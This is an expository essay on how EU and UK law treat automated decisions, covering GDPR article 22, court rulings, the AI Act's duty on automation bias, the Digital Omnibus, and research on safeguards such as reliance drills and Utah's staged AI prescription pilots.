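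The GDPR allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but article 22 does not list them. A benefits office would normally need such a law, so an applicant's right to human review depends largely on what his parliament wrote. The preamble recommends human intervention in these cases too, but it cannot create a duty by itself.

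The right to an explanation also depends on the word "solely". The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least those that article 22 covers. An office that adds a human reviewer may therefore avoid both the restriction on using its software and the duty to explain it.

### What counts as taking part

The first detailed test came from the Article 29 Working Party, the committee of EU data-protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board. In guidelines of October 2017, revised in February 2018, it warned that a controller cannot avoid article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Whoever reviews the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and consider all the relevant data. Controllers should also record in their risk assessment how far people take part in a decision and at what stage.

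This test works for the official who clicks "confirm" on every flag without opening the file. She could change the outcome but considers no data, so her refusals are still solely automated. The test works less well for the official who reads the payslips, assumes the system must know better, and refuses. She has the authority and competence to decide otherwise, and she has looked at everything in the file. The guidelines treat a decision as human if someone reviews a recommendation and takes other factors into account, but they set no minimum weight for those factors.

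The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, came closer to her case in guidance on AI first published in 2020. It said that decisions an organisation intends humans to make can become solely automated in practice because of automation bias or because reviewers cannot interpret the software's output. It warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Under this approach, the organisation has to supply the proof rather than the applicant.

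The Dutch data-protection authority, which consulted on a guide to meaningful human intervention in 2025, also looked at reviewers' working conditions, such as time pressure and screen design. An office's own records are sometimes enough to tell whether an official really decided. If she confirmed 500 flags in a 40-hour week, she had an average of less than five minutes for each. Her rate of agreement is weaker evidence, since an attentive official also agrees with correct flags.

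Dutch courts have disagreed about what an organisation must show. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that a specialist team of employees had reviewed its software's findings. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this as real human intervention in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its employees' part was much more than symbolic. On that approach, an organisation that relies on a review team needs evidence of what the team did.

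### When the score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union got around some of these difficulties in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score and asked it to delete data the applicant considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors it used and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

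If the Court had accepted that argument, the borrower would have had nobody to ask. The lender had made the decision but could not explain the score, while SCHUFA could explain the score but had supposedly decided nothing. The Court reasoned in three steps:

1. The word "decision" in article 22 is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. SCHUFA calculates that probability by automated profiling.
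3. The result affects the borrower significantly, because a lender that receives too low a score refuses the loan in almost all cases, as the German court had found.

The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. It also held that article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so the prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it. This addresses one of Bygrave's complaints about the Directive, under which some countries let an automated decision stand until somebody objected.

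The SCHUFA judgment partly closes the gap left by reviewers who passively follow a score. Suppose that a lender's staff spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 applications with low scores and refuse 980 of them. Under the regulators' test, the borrowers would have to argue about whether the staff had really considered each application in that time. The judgment would probably treat the score itself as the decision, because the lender follows it in almost all cases. A court can use the lender's figures to establish how often it follows the score, without deciding what any employee was thinking.

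But those figures don't show whether staff deferred to the score or agreed with it. If the score is very accurate, attentive staff may also refuse 980 of the 1,000, and the bureau would face the same restriction. This is easier to defend than it looks, because the borrowers' prospects depend on the score in both cases, and they need an explanation from SCHUFA whether or not the lender's staff were paying attention.

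The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", so it is uncertain whether article 22 covers a score that leads to refusal seven times in ten. The case also involved two organisations, whereas a housing office that runs its own software is responsible for both the flag and the refusal, and the applicant can ask it about both. He could still argue that the flag is a decision in the Court's broad sense, but he could not rely on the gap in protection that concerned the Court.

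A credit bureau whose score counts as a decision also needs an exception that allows the scoring. SCHUFA has no loan contract with the borrower, so it would normally need a law authorising the scoring or the borrower's explicit consent. The Court seriously doubted that the German provision on scoring was a valid law for this purpose, but left the question to the German court.

### What the person can ask the scorer to explain

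After an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. In February 2025 the Court held that she could require the firm to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach its result, because she needed this information to contest the decision effectively.

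The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

An explanation of that kind would have helped the housing applicant. Suppose the office had told him that the software recorded his March income as 1,900 euros and would not have flagged him at 1,500. He could have seen that his March payslip showed 1,400 and known which document to send. A list of the software's equations would not have helped him find the error.

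Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that companies must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then balances the two sides' interests. They do not have to reveal every secret to the customer, but a country may not rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake. This revives the Tricot commission's idea that outside experts should be able to examine the reasoning behind a result.

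An account of what the software did still does not show how an official used its output. If she read the file and deferred to her office's own flag, article 22 may not apply, and the applicant may then have no right to the account.

### The British version

UK courts do not have to follow Court of Justice judgments made since the end of 2020. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also replaced article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which have been in force since February 2026.

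Article 22A puts the regulators' test into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful".

Article 22B's prohibition is much narrower than the EU's. It applies mainly to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin. Even these decisions can be solely automated if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and either a law authorises the decision or a contract makes it necessary. For ordinary data, such as income, an organisation may fully automate the decision on almost any lawful ground. The main exception is a new ground, "recognised legitimate interests", which covers purposes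 such as preventing crime.

Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The organisation must inform the person about the decision, and must enable him to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For the housing applicant, the two systems compare roughly as follows:

| How the office refuses him | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| The software sends the refusal | Forbidden unless a law with suitable safeguards allows it | Allowed with the article 22C safeguards |
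| An official confirms every flag without reading the file | Same as above, because her involvement is a token | Same as above, because her involvement is not meaningful |
| An official reads the payslips but defers to the flag | Probably outside article 22, unless the SCHUFA reasoning extends to the flag | Probably outside the new articles |

The British approach weakens one reason for employing token reviewers. In the EU, having a human reviewer may make an otherwise forbidden decision lawful, so an organisation has much to gain by pretending that the reviewer decides. In the UK, if the data are not sensitive, having a reviewer usually only spares the organisation from providing the safeguards required for automated decisions. It can instead automate openly and spend its staff's time on people who object.

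This disadvantages people who do not object. An applicant who asks for a review is entitled to "human intervention", but the Act uses "meaningful" only in its definition of a solely automated decision. A reviewer who glanced at the refusal and repeated it would defeat the safeguard's purpose, but the applicant might struggle to prove that the reviewer had breached its wording.

The Secretary of State could settle that point under article 22D, by making regulations on whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. The regulations may also specify which effects are significant and add detail to the safeguards. Both Houses of Parliament must approve them. This power could make the law more precise, for example by ruling out reviewers who spend less than a set time on each file. But a minister who wanted faster decisions could also use it to declare that a supervisor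 who samples one refusal in fifty is meaningfully involved.

The way organisations choose which cases get human attention can raise a separate legal problem. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) consider software that withholds predictions that are too uncertain and leaves those decisions to an unaided person. Predictions are often less certain for groups that are under-represented in the data, so two borrowers who are equally likely to repay might go through different procedures, and the one from the under-represented group might wait longer for an answer. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They consider it legally safer to show every prediction and mark the uncertain ones with a warning, although that also carries a risk of discrimination.

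Sargeant and colleagues also note that a reviewer can predict no better than the software whether someone will default on a loan or commit another crime. A legal test of whether the reviewer was meaningfully involved therefore cannot assume that she could tell whether the prediction was right.

### The AI Act's warning about automation bias

Under data-protection law, the test is whether a person took part in a decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers how well equipped that person is to take part. Article 14 requires providers, who develop AI systems or put their name to them, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Under article 14(4)(b), providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier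 believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

The high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, and most AI that assesses creditworthiness. However, the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The housing office's flag, which compares an income with a limit, might well fall outside that definition. Ordinary accounting software such as Horizon would too, and so, probably, would the averaging in Robodebt. People can defer to a simple program as readily as to a complicated one, but the Act doesn't require anyone to warn users of these simple programs about this.

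Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion the European Parliament gave while the Act was being drafted, which warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgement and that putting a human in the loop would not always work as a corrective. Parliament wanted safety by design as well as oversight by trained people. The final preamble no longer discusses automation bias explicitly, but the Act still includes a duty to keep overseers aware of it.

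They mainly criticise the Act for giving this duty to the wrong organisation, or at least to only one of the right ones. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls the overseer's workload, her training and what she has to answer for. If a housing office gives her too many files, the software's supplier can do little about it. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias.

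Laux and Ruschemeier suggest reading the two articles together. The Act names automation bias, so the support a deployer must give its overseers should plausibly include help against it, as far as the deployer controls the causes. There is also a case for starting with providers, because one provider may sell to a hundred offices, and all of them benefit if its screen shows the payslips before the flag.

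They also fear that providers will think they can meet the duty by adding a notice to the manual. They argue that this isn't enough because article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider should have to check whether its measures work. This interpretation is reasonable, but no court has yet adopted it. Read literally, the duty is much weaker, and a reminder did little to help the pilots in the engine-fire study.

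Enforcement would be difficult even on the stronger reading. One bad decision rarely proves bias, so a court would need many decisions, or an experiment that recreated office conditions, which would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the parties to rely instead on experts, who could examine what the overseers had been told about automation bias and when they made their decisions.

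It is also sometimes unclear what an unbiased overseer would have done. In an example they take from other researchers, the provider of a hiring system promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system misses the provider's target. An overseer who accepts the list might be deferring to the computer, or she might have concluded that a difference of one person is not unfair. EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's figure.

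This objection is strongest for judgements about fairness and weak where a payslip can settle the question. A regulator can also enforce a design duty without proving what happened in a particular case. It could ask the provider for tests in which trained people used the system while some of its outputs were deliberately wrong. If they missed most of the errors, the regulator would have evidence against the design before the system had harmed anyone.

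Laux and Ruschemeier similarly propose that the technical standards that will help providers comply should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that the duty can develop as the evidence does. The Act allows this, since the words "remain aware" do not prescribe any particular measure. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a provider worried about automation bias might encourage overseers to reject the system's outputs too often.

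In one situation the Act requires more than awareness. When a high-risk system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data, such as an image of his face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Some police, border and asylum work is exempt. This requirement is much closer to the American rule of 1988 on computer matches, because it prescribes a check instead of a state of mind. Skitka's experiment with pairs of students suggests that adding a second person does not guarantee fewer errors, though the student acting as co-pilot was not making a separate check.

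### What the Digital Omnibus has changed so far

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on AI is now law, but the part that would rewrite article 22 is still a proposal.

The AI part is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation postpones article 14 and the other duties for high-risk systems. For systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes benefits and credit, these duties were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the same new date. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the date has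 moved from August 2027 to August 2028. As of December 2026, therefore, no provider yet has a binding duty under article 14 to keep overseers aware of automation bias.

According to the preamble to the European Union regulation, the delay is partly due to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up their supervision systems. If the duties had been enforced without standards, providers would have had to guess what effective oversight required. The extra time could also allow the standards to include the research that Laux and Ruschemeier want. Meanwhile, organisations can keep using the systems without complying with article 14.

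The same regulation weakened a training duty that already applied to deployers. Article 4 of the AI Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development. According to the preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones in particular. The change matters because training about automation bias could have formed part of that literacy, and deployers had no explicit duty about the bias elsewhere in the Act.

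The proposed change to article 22 is mostly about contracts. At present, the GDPR allows a solely automated decision if it is "necessary" for a contract. The Article 29 Working Party read this narrowly, and said a company could not rely on it if a less intrusive method would work as well. Under the Commission's wording, a decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it. The Commission also wanted to replace the person's "right not to be subject to" such decisions with a list of situations in which organisations may make them. Since the Court held in SCHUFA that article 22 is already a prohibition, this second change might have less effect than it appears to.

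EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from a network of European digital-rights groups, objects that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The objection has force for a borrower, because once a lender no longer has to justify automating its decisions, her main protection is a review after the refusal, and the proposal does nothing to improve that review. But a person could in theory make almost any decision that a computer makes, and if that were enough to make automation unnecessary, the contract exception would hardly ever apply. The proposal would make little difference to the housing applicant, because a public office decides his claim under a law, not a contract.

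The member states first dropped the Commission's amendment in an early compromise, which EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported with approval. By June 2026 they had put an amendment back, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). That draft appears to restore the language of a right while keeping the Commission's point about contracts. Its preamble adds that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive, but it no longer includes a comparison with a human decision.

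The governments failed to agree on a revised text on 7 October but adopted a negotiating position two weeks later (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Article 22 keeps its 2016 wording until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect.

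## Which safeguards reduce overreliance?

Whatever happens to article 22, European law will continue to depend on people who review what computers produce, and so will many laws elsewhere. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that people can do what these laws ask of them. He studied 41 policy documents that deal with human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk scores that American courts and a child-protection agency use. He found three approaches:

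- Twenty documents restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, as the GDPR does.
- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Wisconsin's supreme court, for example, let judges consider a risk score when sentencing because they remained free to depart from it.
- Seven ask for human involvement that is "meaningful".

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green considers the first approach the weakest, because an agency can escape the restriction by adding a nominal reviewer. He objects to the second because people who are free to override an algorithm tend to do it badly. Police in London judged three times as many of a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain defendants whose scores supported release, and they are often harsher when the defendant is Black.

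The third approach usually requires reviewers to understand the algorithm, consider all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree with the algorithm. Green objects that most reviewers in high-stakes settings already have that authority, that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong outputs, and that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

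He also argues that requiring a reviewer does harm because it makes a poor system look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm's precision, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

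Green would instead require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision before adopting it. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people would decide alone. In the mixed cases, people would also decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

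An agency that planned to rely on reviewers would have to test them with the algorithm, first using members of the public in a laboratory and then using practitioners. Until it produced evidence from these tests, its reviewers would be presumed ineffective. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council's approval before a department uses surveillance technology.

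Testing reviewers before adoption puts the burden on the organisation that can best bear it, but a small housing office could hardly run such experiments alone. Offices that buy the same software could share the cost. Such a test also measures reviewers before months of correct flags have led them to stop checking, so Green wants agencies to keep monitoring them afterwards.

### Reasons to keep them

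De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reached a more hopeful conclusion in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the software sometimes displayed a miscalculated risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges this result but thinks most of the evidence supports the opposite conclusion.

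Much of that evidence concerns predictions that a reviewer cannot check, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. It is a good reason to distrust reviewers who second-guess risk scores, but it applies less to reviewers who can check a flag about someone's income against a payslip.

Some defenders of human review argue that software can miss problems it isn't designed to check for. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend a pilot in which AI software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The board warned that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may spend months or years on an outdated treatment. A renewal can match the old prescription perfectly and still be an omission error, because nobody considered whether the patient should stop taking the medicine. This is a fair argument for having a doctor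 review renewals, provided the doctor assesses the patient and doesn't just compare the renewal with the previous prescription.

Green does not want governments to remove reviewers and let algorithms run unsupervised. He calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight. Researchers have tested several designs, with mixed results.

### Warnings and training

A safeguard can reduce overreliance just by making people reject more flags, whether right or wrong. For example, if 900 of 1,000 flags are right, an official who accepts 95 per cent of the right ones and 70 per cent of the wrong ones makes 115 errors: she rejects 45 right flags and accepts 70 wrong ones. A warning then makes her warier, and she accepts 88 per cent of the right flags and 55 per cent of the wrong ones. Her overreliance has fallen, but she now makes 163 errors, because she rejects 108 right flags and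 accepts 55 wrong ones. To improve accuracy, a safeguard has to help her tell right flags from wrong ones.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people used advice from a language model to solve logic problems from a law-school admission test and estimate numbers from images. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was uncertain about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some settings, people became more confident after misjudging whether to rely on the advice. Disclaimers cost almost nothing, which helps to explain their popularity, but these results give an office little reason to expect much from them.

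Training seems to work better when people experience the software failing. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the software give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen the failures later checked significantly more of the relevant information before acting on a diagnosis, though still not always enough. The experiment was small and brief, so it does not show how often an office would have to repeat such training.

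### Explanations

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that lead people to consider the evidence themselves from those that help them understand the AI and its reliability. An explanation can do either. Next to the housing flag, the software might display "income was the most important factor", which is true but gives the official nothing to check. If it instead displayed "tax record for March: 1,900 euros" beside the March payslip for 1,400, the official could easily see the mistake.

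This difference may account for much of the disagreement about explanations. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have often found that explanations cause overreliance, and Green cites an experiment in which people trusted an algorithm more even when the explanation had no basis in how it worked. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), however, summarises research in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions, as long as the explanations made checking a suggestion easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

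More detailed explanations are not necessarily better. Green cites another experiment in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting and correcting its errors. A long explanation also takes time to read, and an official may mistake reading it for checking the decision.

### Showing uncertainty or withholding the output

Software that estimates probabilities can report when it is unsure. Both of the designs that Sargeant and colleagues compare, withholding uncertain predictions and showing them with a warning flag, require a threshold. If p̂ is the predicted probability that a borrower will repay, the uncertainty in bits is:

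H = −p̂·log₂ p̂ − (1 − p̂)·log₂(1 − p̂)

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is highest for a yes-or-no prediction, at 1, when the probability is 50 per cent, and falls to 0 when the probability is 0 or 100 per cent. With a threshold of 0.72, the software would withhold or flag every prediction with a probability between about 20 and 80 per cent.

Software that marks its uncertain outputs lets people concentrate on fewer cases. If it makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 outputs and marks 200 outputs as uncertain, including 60 of the mistakes, reading only the marked files at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, compared with 167 for all of them. But the other 40 mistakes are unmarked, and the official may assume they are correct. An out-of-date tax record can cause this kind of mistake, since the software can rate a calculation as certain even when it used the wrong income.

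Sargeant and colleagues also warn that probabilities accurate for the whole population can be misleading for a particular group. People often misinterpret displayed uncertainty, and Sargeant and colleagues leave open whether a warning flag would improve decisions in practice.

Withholding advice on some decisions can also change how often people accept it on others. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight financial decisions with AI advice. In half the conditions, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions. On the last two decisions, everyone received a recommendation that differed from their own first choice. Among the 115 participants who rated their financial skills highest, 38 per cent switched to the recommendation if the AI had always given advice, compared with 53 per cent if it had sometimes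 withheld it. Among the others, the share fell from 73 to 68 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

According to the paper, people who trust their own judgement find weighing advice tiring, and receiving none gives them a rest. All the advice in the experiment was sound, so it found a remedy for underreliance among confident people. If those people also became more receptive to wrong advice, the same design could increase overreliance. An office that withholds uncertain outputs should therefore test how its staff respond to the wrong outputs it still shows them.

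### Deciding first

If an official has to record her own decision before the flag appears, she must at least look for evidence. Green considers this one of the more promising ideas. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two similar designs, one that made people wait for the AI's advice and one that showed it only on request. In their study of 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice immediately with an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an office that adopts one should expect complaints and attempts to get round it.

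Deciding first also uses up most of the time the software was meant to save. If each file takes ten minutes instead of two, 1,000 files take 167 hours instead of 33. In many experiments, people give their own first answer too much weight, so the official may stick to her mistake even when the flag is right. And she can satisfy the rule by entering a hasty guess.

To limit the extra work, an office could choose a random tenth of cases and ask officials to decide those before seeing the software's output. This would protect only the applicants in that tenth, but it would give managers a record of what officials conclude without the software.

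### Checking before acting against someone

Independent verification, which a 1988 US law requires for computer matches, does not depend on how much an official trusts the output. It also takes less time than reviewing every file, because only the proposed refusals need checking. If the software recommends refusing 300 of 1,000 people, checking those 300 at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, compared with about 167 hours for everyone.

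Robodebt is a good argument for requiring a second source, because a single fortnight's pay record could have disproved a debt calculated from averaged income. But the second source must be independent. If an employer sent the same wrong figure to the tax office and to the applicant, comparing the two documents would seem to confirm that figure.

According to Green, some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff override an algorithm. This can discourage careless or prejudiced overrides, but it also makes following a wrong output easier than overriding it. An agency could instead require a written reason for every decision against a person, whether or not staff agree with the algorithm.

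### Why an override rate is ambiguous

Managers and regulators often look at how frequently reviewers reject the computer's output. Green points out that European guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really deciding. But reviewers also agree often when the software is usually right. In the terms of the accuracy formula, where p is the share of right outputs, a the share of those that the reviewer accepts and c the share of wrong outputs that she catches:

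override rate = p·(1 − a) + (1 − p)·c

One observed number cannot determine three unknown ones. Each of these reviewers overrides 20 of 1,000 outputs, or 2 per cent:

| Situation | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software is 98% right; reviewer catches every mistake | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Software is 90% right; reviewer catches a fifth of the mistakes | 20 | 0 | 80 |
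| Software is 90% right; reviewer overrides at random | 2 | 18 | 116 |

A high override rate is ambiguous too, since it may come from good error detection, unreliable software or a reviewer who dislikes computers. If managers set a minimum rate, staff can meet it by rejecting correct outputs. Green recommends improving an algorithm that needs frequent overrides, or no longer using it.

To interpret the rate, an office needs to know how many of the accepted outputs were wrong. It could draw a random sample of finished cases and have a second official decide them without seeing the flag or the first decision. The office would then need to investigate disagreements, because the second official can also be mistaken. *State of Utah's Healthcare AI*, a presentation on the Doctronic pilot, reports that doctors agreed with the software about as often as with one another. Agreement among doctors is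 a better standard than perfect agreement, though the comparison is most informative if the doctors reached their view before seeing the software's.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

An office can measure c directly by giving reviewers outputs it knows are wrong. The 2024 paper *Reliance Drills* proposes this as a routine exercise. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice them.

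The test needs enough planted errors to estimate an official's catch rate reliably. If she catches 30 of 50, her measured rate is 60 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be between about 46 and 74 per cent. With only ten planted errors, the estimate would be too imprecise to be much use. The test also needs correct outputs, because otherwise an official who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

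Fifty planted files take about eight hours of an official's time at ten minutes each. The office must intercept her decisions on these files so that a planted error never reaches a real applicant. It must also make the planted errors as hard to spot as the software's own. Officials who know about the drills may look more carefully at every file, which helps while the drills continue. But if managers punish individuals for missing errors, staff may protect themselves by rejecting too much. The results are more useful for judging workload and screen design than for judging individuals, because an office where most people miss the same error probably has a problem that no individual can fix.

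### Utah's review in stages

Utah has tried a different approach, which starts with full review and reduces it as the software proves reliable. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues new acne prescriptions to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system works from photographs of the face and structured clinical data. It can prescribe only approved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne.

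*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes a pilot with three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. The system then issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them daily up to the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

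How much can the first stage detect? If a share r of prescriptions is wrong and the physician notices a share c of those, the chance that she catches at least one in n independent cases is:

1 − (1 − r·c)ⁿ

If a physician notices 60 per cent of wrong prescriptions, her chance of catching at least one among 100 patients is 95 per cent when one prescription in 20 is wrong, about 45 per cent when one in 100 is wrong, and about 6 per cent when one in 1,000 is wrong. Even after 500 patients, her chance of catching the rarest of these faults is only about 26 per cent. The first stages are therefore likely to reveal common faults but not rare ones. They could also miss a fault that affects a small group, since a group that makes up 2 per cent of patients would supply only about two of the first 100.

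Some errors would go unnoticed however many reviews took place. A physician who judges the same photographs as the system may make the same wrong diagnosis. If she reviews only prescriptions, she will miss people who should have received one but did not. In the second and third stages, she can discover a mistake only after the patient has the prescription.

Agreement can also be a misleading test for moving to the next stage, because less careful checking can raise agreement and so end the checking sooner. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations. In a separate Utah pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement above 98 per cent for the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews in advance, and above 99 per cent for the next 1,000. If 5 per cent of a system's renewals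 are wrong, a physician who catches 20 per cent of the errors and rejects no correct renewals will agree 99 per cent of the time, and the system will pass the first test. If the physician catches 60 per cent of the errors instead, agreement falls to 97 per cent and the same system fails.

The state looks at more than how often the software and clinicians agree. In the Doctronic pilot, the company graded each disagreement by medical risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, reports no serious safety incidents and no disagreement above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers found possible weaknesses to deliberate manipulation. Grading disagreements is better than counting them, because one dangerous disagreement matters more than ten about the size of a tube, but it covers only the cases in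 which a clinician disagreed.

Doctronic's scheme also takes account of differences between medicines. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article from the law firm Dinsmore, a physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and later reviews cover a random sample of about 10 per cent. Counting each class separately prevents correct renewals of asthma medicine from being treated as evidence that the system renews blood-pressure tablets correctly. Once sampling starts, if a fault affects ten patients, there is about a 65 per cent chance that the sample will include at least one of them, and a reviewer must still recognise the fault.

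The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes episodic instead of continuous. The objection is strongest where a mistake can do serious harm before the next sample is reviewed. For a mild acne cream, a physician who examines 20 cases properly may protect patients better than one who approves 500 almost identical prescriptions. Openly reducing review also avoids pretending that a person decided every case. Nolla's agreement with the state also addresses part of Green's worry about blame. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs.

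Utah could learn more from the same number of reviews. In the first stage, physicians could choose a treatment from the photographs before seeing the system's choice, so that they wouldn't agree with it out of deference. They could also examine a sample of the people the system gave no treatment. In the later stages, the state could add a few cases with known errors to each week's sample and postpone further cuts in review if physicians missed too many of them.
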